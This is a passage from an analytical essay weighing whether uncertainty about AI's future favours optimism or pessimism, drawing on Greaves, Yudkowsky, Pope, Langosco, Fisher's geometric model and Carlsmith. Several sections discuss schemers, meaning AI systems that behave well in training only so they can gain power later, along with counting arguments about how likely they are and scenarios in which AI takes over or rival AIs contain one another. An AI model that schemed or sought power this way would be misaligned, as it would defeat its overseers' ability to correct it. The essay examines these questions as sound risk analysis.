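Greaves thinks other cases, which she calls cases of complex cluelessness, are much harder. In these cases, people have some reason to think that the unforeseen effects of one action would tend to be much better than those of another, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

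Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The usual estimate of its benefits counts only the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Unlike the stories about the old lady, these arguments aren't symmetrical. Greaves sees no plausible rule that would require a credence of 50% whenever the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

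AI is mostly a complex case. Some of its effects are simple, such as a popular chatbot changing when people go to bed and therefore which children they have. But for the effects people argue about, there are specific reasons to expect good and specific reasons to expect harm. Earlier technologies have on the whole done more good than harm, and AI may help with other threats to humanity. But a more intelligent species may displace a less intelligent one, and difficult projects often fail at the first attempt. A record of past inventions and an argument about first attempts aren't symmetrical, so ignorance doesn't justify giving good and bad surprises equal probability.

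Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should have imprecise credences, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Ignorance of this kind leaves the direction open only if the expected value is positive on some of those probabilities and negative on others. For example, if a good surprise is worth +1 and a bad one −1, someone whose credence that the next big surprise from AI will be bad runs from 30% to 70% has expected values from +0.4 to −0.4, so the direction is open. If their credence runs from 60% to 80%, the expected values run from −0.2 to −0.6, so they expect the surprise to be bad even though they are still very unsure.

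Even if ignorance is best represented by a set of probabilities, the set offers little practical guidance. Greaves considers two rules for acting on it. A liberal rule permits an action unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, while a restrictive rule permits an action only if no alternative is better on any of them. If some of the probabilities favour pressing ahead with AI and others favour pausing, the liberal rule permits both and the restrictive rule permits neither. Cowen's advice to "take the plunge" doesn't follow from either rule. Greaves allows that sceptics of this approach may be right and that people should settle on a precise credence, in which case they will have a view about direction.

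*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. *Clues for Consequentialists* is more hopeful. It argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though people don't know most of the effects of any one action. That would help with AI if people agreed on which past cases were similar enough to count, but Alexander's rival base rates show that they don't.

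Cowen's earlier reply to Lenman, *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), limits how far his later agnosticism can go. In Lenman's example, a commander must choose between two beaches for the D-Day landings. The choice may decide the future of civilisation, but the commander knows only that a dog will break its leg on one of the beaches. Cowen accepts that many people would think the dog hardly matters next to such large unknowns, but he denies that this reasoning extends to large immediate harms. He argues that people should stop a terrorist from setting off a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, even though saving the city might lead to the birth of a future Hitler. He also argues that a disaster that destroyed 99.9999% of the intelligent life in the universe would more likely than not be horrible even in the very long run.

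By the same reasoning, people can call human extinction bad without tracing its effects over thousands of years. Cowen's agnosticism about AI then has to be about whether the catastrophe will happen. If it would come within a few decades, whether it will happen is a much narrower question than the one Lenman raised.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more sweeping argument from what he calls unawareness. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, by Richard Yetter Chappell, sets out the argument and then rejects it. To prefer one action to another because of all its consequences for everyone, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up every possible consequence, would rate it higher. DiGiovanni argues that people haven't thought of many possibilities and grasp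 others only in outline, so they have no reason to expect that this idealised self would rate the action higher, lower or the same. He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds.

This view goes further than saying that good and bad surprises are equally likely, because it rules out that judgment too. It also applies to far more than AI. Chappell observes that it would leave people with no impartial reason to expect nuclear war to be worse than peace, and he is more confident that this conclusion is wrong than that all the premises are right. He grants that long-run effects are extremely hard to judge, but he thinks it is premature to say that nobody could reach a reasonable view of them, however carefully they investigated. He suggests starting from the assumption that actions that look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good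 in the long run.

A commenter replies by imagining an "Anti-Richard", who thinks a nuclear war would be good overall, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful, or because humanity would die out and aliens with better values would take over. The commenter asks why anyone should trust Chappell's best guess over Anti-Richard's. The commenter argues that people can trust their judgement that jumping off a cliff is deadly, because evolution weeded out those who thought otherwise, but nothing similar has corrected their judgements about the whole future. Chappell answers that a sceptic can make the same demand about any philosophical question, including whether the past is a guide to the future.

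The commenter's test is useful for AI regardless of who is right about nuclear war. Forecasters can find out within months or years whether they were right about what the next systems would do, and learn from their mistakes. They can't do this for effects over centuries. The claim that nothing can be said about direction is therefore much more plausible for AI's distant effects than for surprises in the next few years.

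### How to report what nobody knows

Some of the disagreement comes from what people mean when they state a credence. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Richard Ngo (2023) uses the term "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, for possible flaws or gaps in someone's picture of the world that they can't account for directly. For example, someone 200 years ago trying to guess which science would be moving fastest in 2023 would probably have had no concept of computer science.

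Some people report what their own picture of AI implies, while others first make an allowance for what that picture might be missing. Someone in the second group who can't imagine any future in which humanity cooperates with aliens might still give it a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. If they hear another person put the risk from AI at 90%, they will assume that the figure already includes such an allowance and object that nobody can predict the future that well. The conversation then never gets to the reasons for the 90%. Ngo says this kept happening when he debated Yudkowsky. He recommends making claims about one's own picture instead, such as seeing "vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive".

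Ngo also describes a habit of treating unknown outcomes as if they were known to be good or bad. Suppose someone puts 60% on an AI catastrophe, 10% on things going well, and 30% on possibilities they can't describe. Ngo says people, himself included, often add the 30% to whichever side they think doesn't have the burden of proof. This person would report a 60% risk if they thought catastrophe had to be proved, and 90% if they thought safety did. He calls the practice unprincipled. Adding the 30% to the safe side is Alexander's fallacy, and adding it to the catastrophe side is the same mistake in reverse.

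Some commenters on Ngo's post doubt that clearer communication would resolve the dispute. One suspects that Cowen and Yudkowsky really disagree about whether to reason about AI the same way as about other technologies. Another says uncertainty makes them more pessimistic, because it must be hard to align a system when nobody can predict even its basic properties.

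## The argument that surprises in a first attempt are mostly bad

The commenter whose uncertainty makes them more pessimistic is making an argument that Yudkowsky has made for years. He agrees that he must be wrong about something important. But because people are trying to do something very hard for the first time, he expects most of his errors to involve difficulties he overlooked, and few to involve an easy solution.

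### The rocket and the miracle

Yudkowsky gave his best-known version of the argument in *Full Transcript*, after one of the Bankless hosts asked what a good outcome from AI would look like. He said it would look like him being wrong. He compared AI developers to a team writing a new operating system who have heard of computer security but doubt that it is really difficult. Such a team has practically no chance of producing a secure system. He said he was certainly wrong about something, but that people would survive only if the error made the problem easier. Someone building a first rocket will also be wrong about something, but it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel and steer more easily than they had feared.

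The other host suggested that the rocket would blow up instead. Yudkowsky replied that with AI, the explosion would then ignite the atmosphere. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off fusion in the nitrogen in the air. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead, and Yudkowsky thinks their calculations were solid. He says AI systems will bring in more and more money as they grow, until they reach a size at which they destroy everything, and nobody can calculate that size. He thinks researchers would find a safe method if they could try over and over.

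In late 2021, Yudkowsky was hoping for "a miracle that violates some aspect of my background model" (quoted in MIRI, 2024). On 1 April 2022 he announced in a post that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. In it, Yudkowsky called the miracle a positive model violation, meaning that his picture of the problem turns out to be wrong in a way that makes the problem easier. He said these do happen, but are unusual when people attempt something very difficult and hard to understand.

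Elsewhere in the post he made a weaker claim, that surprises that make life easier don't outnumber those that make it harder. This would be true even if half of all surprises were good. He also wrote that if a plan in a field like this one seems at first to have a 40% chance of working, its real chance is zero. That claim is about how much people overrate their own plans, so it doesn't apply to someone who has no plan.

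A commenter on a later discussion thought the word "miracle" was misleading because it suggests a negligible probability. The commenter distinguished surprising developments, such as winning the lottery with a ticket, from events that violate our model of how things work, such as winning without one. For AI, many researchers independently switching to safety work would be a surprising development, while AI systems turning out to be naturally willing to let people correct them would violate Yudkowsky's model. We understand lotteries well enough that nobody should expect to win without a ticket, but we understand the future of AI much less well, so the commenter expects some violations in both directions.

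### When failure is the default

In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, Langosco generalizes the argument by distinguishing default-success situations from default-failure ones. In a default-success situation, such as modern aviation, a disaster usually requires several independent failures at once, such as bad weather, a communication failure and a pilot who doesn't follow the checklist. In a default-failure situation, any one of several faults is enough. For example, when Langosco writes a program of a kind he hasn't written many times before, it usually crashes on the first try. Fixing the first bug doesn't prevent a crash, because the second bug would also cause one.

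He sees failure as the default when people are doing something for the first time, and also when a competent adversary is trying to break what they have built, as in computer security. He thinks AGI meets both conditions.

Langosco describes a common argument about AGI between Alice, who expects disaster, and Bob, who replies that the future is hard to predict. Alice says that nobody knows how to control AGI or persuade people not to build it, and that every plausible scenario she has heard ends with AGI taking over. Langosco thinks their real disagreement is about whether AGI goes well or badly by default. If Alice is right about that, Bob's uncertainty is a reason for pessimism. Bob would do better to offer a concrete reason for hope, such as evidence that countries are likely to hold off building AGI for 40 years and solve alignment in the meantime.

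Langosco also imagines being in charge of a company's software security and believing that the system is almost certainly insecure. Hearing that he might be wrong because he doesn't completely understand the system wouldn't reassure him, since the parts its defenders misunderstand are good places for an attacker to look. He adds that a forecast can be right overall even when its details are wrong. In February 2020, some people gave about a 90% chance that covid would be a disaster. They were right about that, although they got many of the details wrong, like everyone else.

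His claim that almost all surprises are bad is mainly about technical surprises, and he grants several exceptions. Governments might regulate AI more than expected, more machine-learning researchers might take the risk seriously, or progress might be faster in alignment or in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system. These could combine. For example, regulation might delay AGI by about ten years, and interpretability might give researchers convincing demonstrations that some systems are misaligned, which would make the whole field more careful. He thinks this particular scenario is unlikely, but there are many like it, and in his worked example they lower the probability of disaster from 99% to 90%.

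A project can fail by default even if its surprises aren't mostly bad. Suppose it faces five independent obstacles, each with an 80% chance of being fatal. Its chance of success is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If one obstacle turns out not to exist, the chance rises to 0.16%, and if two turn out not to exist, it rises to 0.8%. These two good surprises make success 25 times as likely, but the project will still almost certainly fail. Langosco's distinction explains why a few good surprises might not be enough, but it doesn't show that good surprises are rare.

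### Pope's objection

Pope contrasts the rocket's engineer with its outside critic in his reply to the Bankless interview. He says Yudkowsky's remark can be read in two ways. He mostly accepts it if it is about optimists, though he dislikes the rocket comparison. As an optimist himself, he agrees that finding out he is wrong about something should make him think alignment is harder than he did before.

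But Pope understood Yudkowsky to be talking about Yudkowsky's own errors, and thinks that if he was, he is making "an extremely serious mistake". Yudkowsky is the outside critic in the comparison, so if one of his arguments for disaster turns out to be wrong, he has less reason to expect disaster.

Bayes' rule supports Pope here. Suppose a critic starts at even odds of disaster, then finds three independent arguments for it, each three times as likely to look convincing if disaster were coming as if it weren't. The odds rise to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If one argument turns out to be worthless, they fall to 9 to 1, or 90%. This fits the rule that a consistent forecaster expects no net surprise, because the critic would have become slightly more confident if the argument had held up.

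Pope can think of only one case in which Yudkowsky's remark would make sense. Someone might start out believing that humanity had a one in a million chance of surviving AI, then find many encouraging arguments and raise the chance to one in 10,000. If they then learned they were wrong about something, the mistake would probably be in one of those arguments, and survival would look less likely again. Pope sees no sign that Yudkowsky reached his view this way, since Yudkowsky usually talks as though most of his beliefs about AI point towards high risk.

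The calculation covers only arguments the critic already has. A critic can also be wrong because they overlooked something, which could be either another obstacle or a solution.

### Heat shields, light bulbs and other people's rockets

Commenters on Pope's essay argued about which of these omissions is more common. One described someone trying to judge how hard it will be to build a rocket before anyone has built one. This person lists the problems that could come up and tries to think of a solution to each. If they notice that the heat of re-entry would destroy the ship but don't think of inventing better heat-resistant tiles, they will be too pessimistic. The commenter saw nothing unusual about such a mistake.

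Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky meant the rarer case of solving a technical problem by accident. It would have been surprising if Thomas Edison had happened to choose tungsten for his light bulb's filament without giving it any thought. In fact the change to tungsten took decades. The first commenter answered that this no longer fitted the conversation, because Yudkowsky had been asked about the chance that anyone would solve the problem at all. Engineers who have noticed the heat can look for better tiles, so they don't need to find them by accident.

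The second commenter agreed that something was missing from the argument and tried to reconstruct it. In this version, if Yudkowsky is right, the problem is harder than people think, as problems usually are, and if he is wrong, it is easier than people think, which is unusual. But this counts Yudkowsky among the "people", and outside observers quite often overestimate difficulty. The commenter also wished Yudkowsky had said whether the relevant expertise is in making AI systems capable or in getting them to do what people want.

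A third commenter argued that a rocket may still crash even if its critic is wrong about the reason. In this version, the builders have steered a small model in their backyard, and the critic warns that the steering may fail outside Earth's gravity. Neither has ever been to space, and both have made mistakes. Getting a ship into orbit and back down intact takes such precision that a mistake in the design will nearly always do harm. The commenter doubted that AI was similar, partly because people raise children to behave morally without understanding very well how they do it.

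Pope and the third commenter can both be right. Suppose 30% of first launches succeed, but a critic gives one rocket only a 5% chance because they believe a particular valve will stick. If they learn the valve is fine, their estimate should go back up to 30%. This is good news, but the launch will still probably fail. Refuting a critic's argument moves their estimate back towards what it would have been without that argument, and for a first attempt that may be low.

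So Yudkowsky's remark holds as a warning to builders and optimists, but it fails if he means that he should expect his own mistakes, on average, to make him more pessimistic. He could still be right that most surprises will be bad. Suppose someone is 99% sure of disaster, and the next surprise has a 90% chance of raising this to 99.5% and a 10% chance of lowering it to 94.5%. The average is still 99%. The good surprise is rare but nine times as large as the bad one, which is roughly what Yudkowsky means by a miracle. In the 2022 post he predicted more bad news, and added that good Bayesians had already allowed for it. If they have, his prediction gives them no reason to be more worried than they already are.

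Langosco is hard to classify as either the engineer or the critic in Pope's argument, because he is a safety researcher who expects disaster. If he is wrong about what the first AGI will be like, some of his reasons for pessimism may fail, but so may any safety technique he designed for the system he expected. Whether the mistake is good news depends on whether his pessimism or his techniques relied on it more. The same is true in his security analogy, where the person who judges the system insecure is also responsible for protecting it. Yudkowsky has also worked on alignment for a long time, but he told Bankless that he couldn't see anything clever to do with current AI methods that wouldn't end in disaster. He therefore has few plans that his mistakes could spoil, so Pope's description of him as an outside critic is fairly accurate.

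### Whether there is only one try

In 2023 Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, launched its new Starship rocket, which exploded before reaching orbit. *The rocket alignment problem part 2* explains that Yudkowsky used the failure to make a point about AI, not to blame Musk. He meant that launching and landing Starship safely would have been beyond human ability if Musk had been obliged to succeed on the first try, and that aligning AGI is this kind of task because a failure would kill everyone.

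Many readers objected that SpaceX could accept losing an uncrewed rocket. One commenter thought the first launch had been far more than 90% likely to fail, so the explosion was hardly a surprise. The spread of the debris was more surprising. SpaceX launched without the intended launch pad because nobody wanted to wait for it, and, according to another commenter, a cloud of pulverised launch pad spread much further than SpaceX had projected and reached places where people live. The US aviation regulator grounded Starship while it investigated. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of a first attempt, in which the builders expect one problem and also get another that they had underestimated.

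Such failures show less clearly how well people do when failure is unacceptable. A commenter argued that capable people usually accept some risk of failure once further preparation isn't worth it, so a record of failed first launches partly reflects choices about when to stop. But SpaceX cut corners even though it was not in much of a race. AI companies are racing each other and, according to the post, will face strong pressure to release systems before they finish testing them.

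Another commenter accepted the comparison for the sake of argument and asked how much more it would cost to develop a rocket without ever losing one. In this commenter's view, an extra 10% would be manageable, doubling the cost would be a serious problem but far from doom, and a tenfold increase would mean solving a hard political problem. The commenter also thought the argument was wrong to equate being unable to retry after a failure with having no opportunity to experiment, since engineers can run many tests before a launch that has to succeed.

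Someone replied that engineers who know what they are doing routinely write extremely reliable code, but almost never on the first try, because they need feedback to catch their mistakes. This person concluded that people have no chance if AI must be perfect on the first try, but didn't accept that it must be, because they expected plenty of opportunities to learn as language models improve.

The value of these opportunities depends on how well lessons from weaker systems apply to a system that could take control. Yudkowsky told Bankless that an organisation that never faces a really smart attacker can believe that asking for a password makes its system secure. It usually discovers its mistake through a disaster. *The rocket alignment problem part 2* mentions the more hopeful possibility that other AI systems, if they are aligned and almost as powerful, might contain the first one that goes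 wrong. People could then survive the first failure and learn from it.

### Easy calls and hard calls

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published in 2025, argues that most errors in predicting the future of AI won't affect the final outcome. The rocket argument is instead about whether errors tend to make outcomes better or worse.

For Yudkowsky and Soares, a prediction is a hard call if it depends on details nobody can work out in advance, and an easy call if nearly every course of events leads to the same result. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes their example of a melting ice cube. Nobody can calculate the exact path it will take, but almost all paths end with melted ice. They think the outcome of building AI smarter than people is likewise easier to predict than the events that lead up to it.

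This is also a reply to Cowen, who argued that every specific story about the distant future is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him about that. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a story in which an AI system wipes out humanity, but in *One Extinction Scenario*, on the book's website, they say it isn't a prediction, because it doesn't take many choices to make any particular path very unlikely. If a story involves ten choices, and each has a 70% chance of going as told, the whole story has about a 3% chance of happening. But the other 97% might end the same way, so an outcome can be likely even if any particular story that leads to it is unlikely.

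Surprises along the way would then have no direction. The movements of individual molecules in the ice are unpredictable, but the ice cube melts however they move. A pessimist who makes the easy call therefore doesn't need to claim that surprises are mostly bad, but does need some way of knowing that almost all paths lead to disaster. For ice, physicists know the outcome from both theory and long experience.

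Critics of the book doubt that AI has anything comparable. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies, without clearly stating their premises or offering a theory that data could refute. Quirk likes the distinction as a starting point, but thinks the comparison with physics suggests the level of confidence people have in a law of nature. He guesses that even Yudkowsky and Soares aren't quite that sure.

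They do say that the title doesn't mean complete certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also on the book's website, they compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink a vial of poison. A brilliant doctor might invent a cure, but nobody should count on it. The comparison works only if the vial contains poison, which their opponents dispute.

### The disputed assumption

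Commenters on Langosco's post made a similar complaint about default-failure. One couldn't see how to reach it without assuming that an accident produces a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) with a more or less random goal, which is the model that sceptics reject. Langosco replied that he wasn't claiming AI was default-failure in the absence of any model. The commenter then said the main disagreement was whether past accidents are a good guide to existential catastrophes. If they were, the commenter said, a very high estimate of the risk would obviously be justified, but the post hadn't argued that they were. Langosco agreed that his post alone shouldn't convince a sceptic, and said that treating alignment as default-failure needs a separate argument.

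One commenter compared the debate to worrying about a huge bomb made from a chemical that nobody has yet produced. Sceptics doubt that anyone can make or store the chemical, or that it would react at all. They don't claim that the bomb would be easy to defuse or that everyone would leave it alone. The matching doubts about AI are whether anyone can build a godlike system, whether anyone will, and whether it would do anything dangerous. Someone else added that even very powerful systems might be easy to align.

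Doubts like these can matter much more than doubts about a single obstacle. In the earlier example, five independent obstacles left a 0.03% chance of success, and removing one barely helped. Suppose instead that all five exist only if one shared assumption is true, such as that advanced AI systems will pursue goals of their own. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and the project succeeds in that case, the chance of success is at least 10%, about 300 times as high.

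## Three reasons unplanned changes tend to do harm

Surprises usually spoil projects like Yudkowsky's rocket and Langosco's buggy programs, for at least three possible reasons. A plan may need many things to go right at once, it may aim at a target so small that most changes miss it, or people may have chosen it because luck made it look good. These reasons apply to plans in general, not just those involving AI. Each holds only under certain conditions, and a plan that doesn't meet them may get good surprises about as often as bad ones.

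### Chains of requirements

Suppose a plan has 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of working, and fails if any step fails. Its chance of succeeding is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Someone who checks the steps one at a time will see that each is likely to work, expect the plan to succeed, and probably get a bad surprise.

If the planner missed some steps and the project really needs 30, its chance of success falls from 36% to about 21%. But the planner may also have missed a shortcut. One new step that replaces ten old ones would raise the chance from 36% to about 57%. We can't tell from the arithmetic which kind of omission is more common.

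It also depends heavily on whether the steps have backups and whether they tend to fail together:

| Twenty steps that each work 95% of the time | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, no backups | 36% |
| All the steps work or fail together | 95% |
| Exactly one step fails every time | 0% |
| Each step has an equally reliable, independent backup | 95% |
| The same backups, but half of each step's failures also disable its backup | 59% |

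When failures share a cause, they occur together in the same few cases. This helps a plan without backups, because more cases have no failures, but it hurts a plan that relies on backups, because the backup is likely to be broken when someone needs it. With good backups, as in modern aviation, a single bad surprise does no harm.

AI safety partly depends on several things all going right. In a 2025 essay on how human-like an AI system's motives must be, Carlsmith divides making those motives safe into four steps. Developers have to get the system to follow instructions where it can't do much damage, make sure it isn't just pretending, make sure the good behaviour carries over to situations where it could do serious damage, and write instructions that rule such damage out. If each step had an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of all four working would be about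 41%.

As a backup, he also wants to restrict what the system can do, in case its motives turn out to be bad. He also expects that if a few copies go wrong, the others will help deal with them. Having many copies provides less protection than it might seem to, because copies of one model share the same training, and whatever makes one go wrong may affect many.

The same arithmetic can make a disaster look unlikely. If an argument for catastrophe has six steps at 50% each, the probability is less than 2%. But each figure should be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened, which is often higher than it seems at the outset. At 80% each, the six steps give 26%. There may also be other routes to the same disaster, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue with their ice cube.

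### Narrow targets

Unlike a step in a chain, which either works or fails, many designs can be more or less good. The biologist Ronald Fisher published a simple model of this for organisms in 1930. Nobody has measured the equivalent quantities for AI, so the model is only an illustration here. Even in biology, *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) treats such abstract models as aids to forming hypotheses about systems too complex to simulate.

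Fisher's model represents an organism as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each trait that matters. One point in that space is the best possible combination of traits, and the organism is at distance *z* from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction. The mutation helps if it brings the organism closer to the best point.

To find how often this happens, let *c* measure how well the move is aimed, from 1 for straight at the target to −1 for straight away from it. By the geometry of triangles, the new squared distance is

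*z*² − 2*zrc* + *r*²

This is smaller than *z*² only if *c* is greater than *r*/2*z*. So it isn't enough for the move to point slightly towards the target, because it also has to make up for its own sideways drift. With many dimensions, nearly all of a random move is sideways. The average of *c* is zero and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 1/√*n*. The probability that the move helps is therefore about

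1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*)

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a quantity following the normal bell curve falls less than *x* standard deviations above its average. With 100 traits, the results are:

| Distance from the target | A change of 0.1 helps | A change of 0.4 helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 2% |
| 3 | 43% | 25% |
| 10 | 48% | 42% |

Close to the target, a large random change is almost certain to do harm. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* also gives this as a consequence of the model. Harm is more likely when there are more traits. A change of 0.4 at distance 1 would help about 16% of the time with 25 traits, but only about 2% of the time with 100. Biologists call the slower adaptation of complex organisms the "cost of complexity".

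Far from the target, good changes are nearly as common as bad ones. If we measure harm by squared distance, the average change is still slightly harmful, because *c* averages zero and leaves an increase of *r*² wherever the design started. At distance 10, a change of size 0.4 adds an average of only 0.16 to a squared distance of 100.

This is a problem for some pessimists. Yudkowsky thinks alignment research is nowhere near a solution. If he is right, and if alignment is anything like Fisher's model, random surprises should help researchers almost as often as they hurt. They wouldn't help enough, though, since even a change of 0.4 aimed straight at the target would cover only 4% of the distance. Surprises tend to be nearly all bad for something that already works and depends on fine adjustment, such as a rocket design that is nearly right.

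The model also assumes a fixed optimum. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* finds that more complex organisms adapt in larger steps when the optimum keeps moving, but in smaller steps when it is fixed. A design that suits today's conditions exactly may need a big change when conditions shift. The formula also covers only random changes, so it is of little use for predicting what happens when engineers test each change and undo the ones that don't work.

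The target can also be a region rather than a point. *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* describes versions in which fitness is "table-like", with a flat top and steep sides. Suppose every design within distance 1 of the centre is equally good. Any change of size 0.4 to a design at distance 0.5 is then harmless, because the design stays within that range. But a random change of size 1 would take it outside the range about 99% of the time. Whether unplanned changes to an AI system would usually be harmful therefore depends on how wide the flat top is and how big the changes are.

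### Counting possible goals

One argument that the target is narrow starts from the number of goals an AI system could have. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives a version of it about schemers, systems that behave well in training only because they plan to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since almost any such goal gives it a reason to perform well in training now and gain power later, while a system that behaves well for any other reason needs a fairly specific goal. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer are enough to take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

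In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply with a parody that applies the same reasoning to a neural network learning to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, and the network in their example trained on only 992 of them. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and practically all of those functions fail on the remaining problems. By this reasoning, the network should have learned nothing useful, but networks like it do learn to add.

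Researchers can produce bad networks in practice by rewarding a network for failing on problems outside its training set. In one experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, the sabotaged networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training started in the same region and reached 98.5%. The networks that ordinary training produces are evidently not a random sample of those that fit the data.

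Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference. As shown earlier, applying that principle to surprises gives three different directions, depending on how the forecaster divides them up. They also doubt that an AI system contains a separate "goal" that training could fill with anything. They think a system learns habits of behaviour, and that people talk about goals to summarise those habits. They put the chance that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

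Their critics answer that nobody serious gives all goals equal weight. One commenter argues that simple goals should count for more, and that counting this way correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. It can still predict scheming. A network that has learned the wrong rule for addition will eventually give wrong answers, but a capable schemer gives right answers in training whatever its goal is, so the training data can't rule out any of those goals.

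Another commenter asks what counting the possibilities adds once each is weighted by how likely it is. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 60%, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong. The same commenter mentions an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI system learned to play a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The system learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this, although countless strange rules would have fitted those games equally well.

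The parody refutes the version of the argument that gives every goal equal weight, but it doesn't justify 0.1%. Refuting one argument for scheming should return people to what they would have believed without it, as with the critic's valve in the previous section. Belrose and Pope have some other evidence, such as the tendency of neural networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer, by contrast, would have to change its behaviour completely on a subtle sign that it could now escape. But more capable systems may need to respond to subtle signs for many other reasons, so this tendency could become weaker evidence over time.

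*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a middle position. It points out that a random chord of a circle has a 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4 chance of being longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle, depending on how someone picks the chord, so "random" means nothing until we know the method. In the comments, the post's author adds that evolution produces legs easily, even though hardly any of the possible sets of DNA for a creature as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. A critic replies that almost any way of choosing an AI system's goals would make friendly ones rare, unless someone built a lot of specific information into the method. The critic also says that most of the work lies in finding out how the details of training change the starting odds. The author agrees that counting gives some evidence.

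A calculation shows how they can both be right. Suppose unfriendly goals outnumber friendly ones by a million to one, but training is ten million times as likely to produce any given friendly goal as any given unfriendly one. Then the odds are ten to one that the system is friendly. If training favours each friendly goal by only a thousand to one, the odds are a thousand to one against. People who disagree about AI mostly disagree about how strongly training favours friendly goals, which we can't learn by counting goals.

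Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, thinks the number is large, because developers train AI systems on human writing and build each one from something similar that already works. Gyges compares pessimists to creationists who calculate the odds of a protein assembling itself by chance, and says this reasoning is like claiming that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long.

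Gyges also overstates the point in saying that the case for near-certain doom is at heart a counting argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is just as critical of Yudkowsky and Soares, but says they rest their case on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and people then invented contraception. The analogy may be poor, but it is about what a selection process produces, which a counting argument leaves out.

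### How exact an AI system's motives must be

Carlsmith, who wrote his 2025 essay shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say. He finds it plausible that today's methods produce systems with strange and tangled motives, and that more powerful systems built the same way would have them too. He disagrees with them about how much strangeness people could survive.

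The old worry in this field is that an AI system's values have to be exactly right. If a very powerful system tries as hard as it can to bring about a future slightly different from what people want, the result may be worth almost nothing to them. Carlsmith grants this for the sake of argument, but he says it applies to a system people would trust to run the universe, and that nobody should be trying to build one. He prefers systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which he thinks leave more room for error.

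He gives the example of an AI system that stays safe partly because it cares about honesty, even when lying would give it more power. Another system cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different idea that agrees with honesty throughout training but not in every imaginable case. The second system can still be safe if it behaves honestly in the situations it actually meets. People also disagree about exactly what counts as honest, and they still trust each other.

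Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would, so their idea of a cat must be different from ours, but they are reliable enough to use on new pictures. Producing the most cat-like image possible would take a much more exact idea. He thinks refusing to seize power is more like recognising a cat, because the system only has to notice that an action is out of bounds and reject it.

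In Fisher's terms, Carlsmith is saying that the target is a broad area rather than the single point assumed in the older worry. He notes that people have argued that values are fragile, but he hasn't seen a similar argument that a small error in a system's reasons for obeying would lead to catastrophe.

Yudkowsky's reply doesn't depend on the target being a point. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is so bad that a near miss is unlikely. He expects a system to get parts of its goal roughly right in training but, once it has new options, to pursue something very different from what its developers hoped for. If he is right, the system would land far from even a wide target.

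Much therefore depends on how different the dangerous situations will be from training. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent system would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid such a large change by raising a system's abilities only while it has no chance to do serious harm, then training and testing it at that level before giving it more freedom. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with later safety research, than about superintelligence.

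Carlsmith takes seriously the problems that remain even with a wide target for an AI's motives. A system told to make money without lying may do so in some other harmful way. A system that cares too little about its rules will break them when the gain is big enough, while one that cares too much may be too cautious to be useful. He calls relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives extremely dangerous and wants to avoid it if possible.

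Carlsmith also complains that people worried about alignment often treat bad behaviour by AI systems as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. A consistent forecaster has to count both. As of 2025, he hadn't seen a worrying case of an AI system going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal, though he added that this could change fast.

### Choosing the option with the best score

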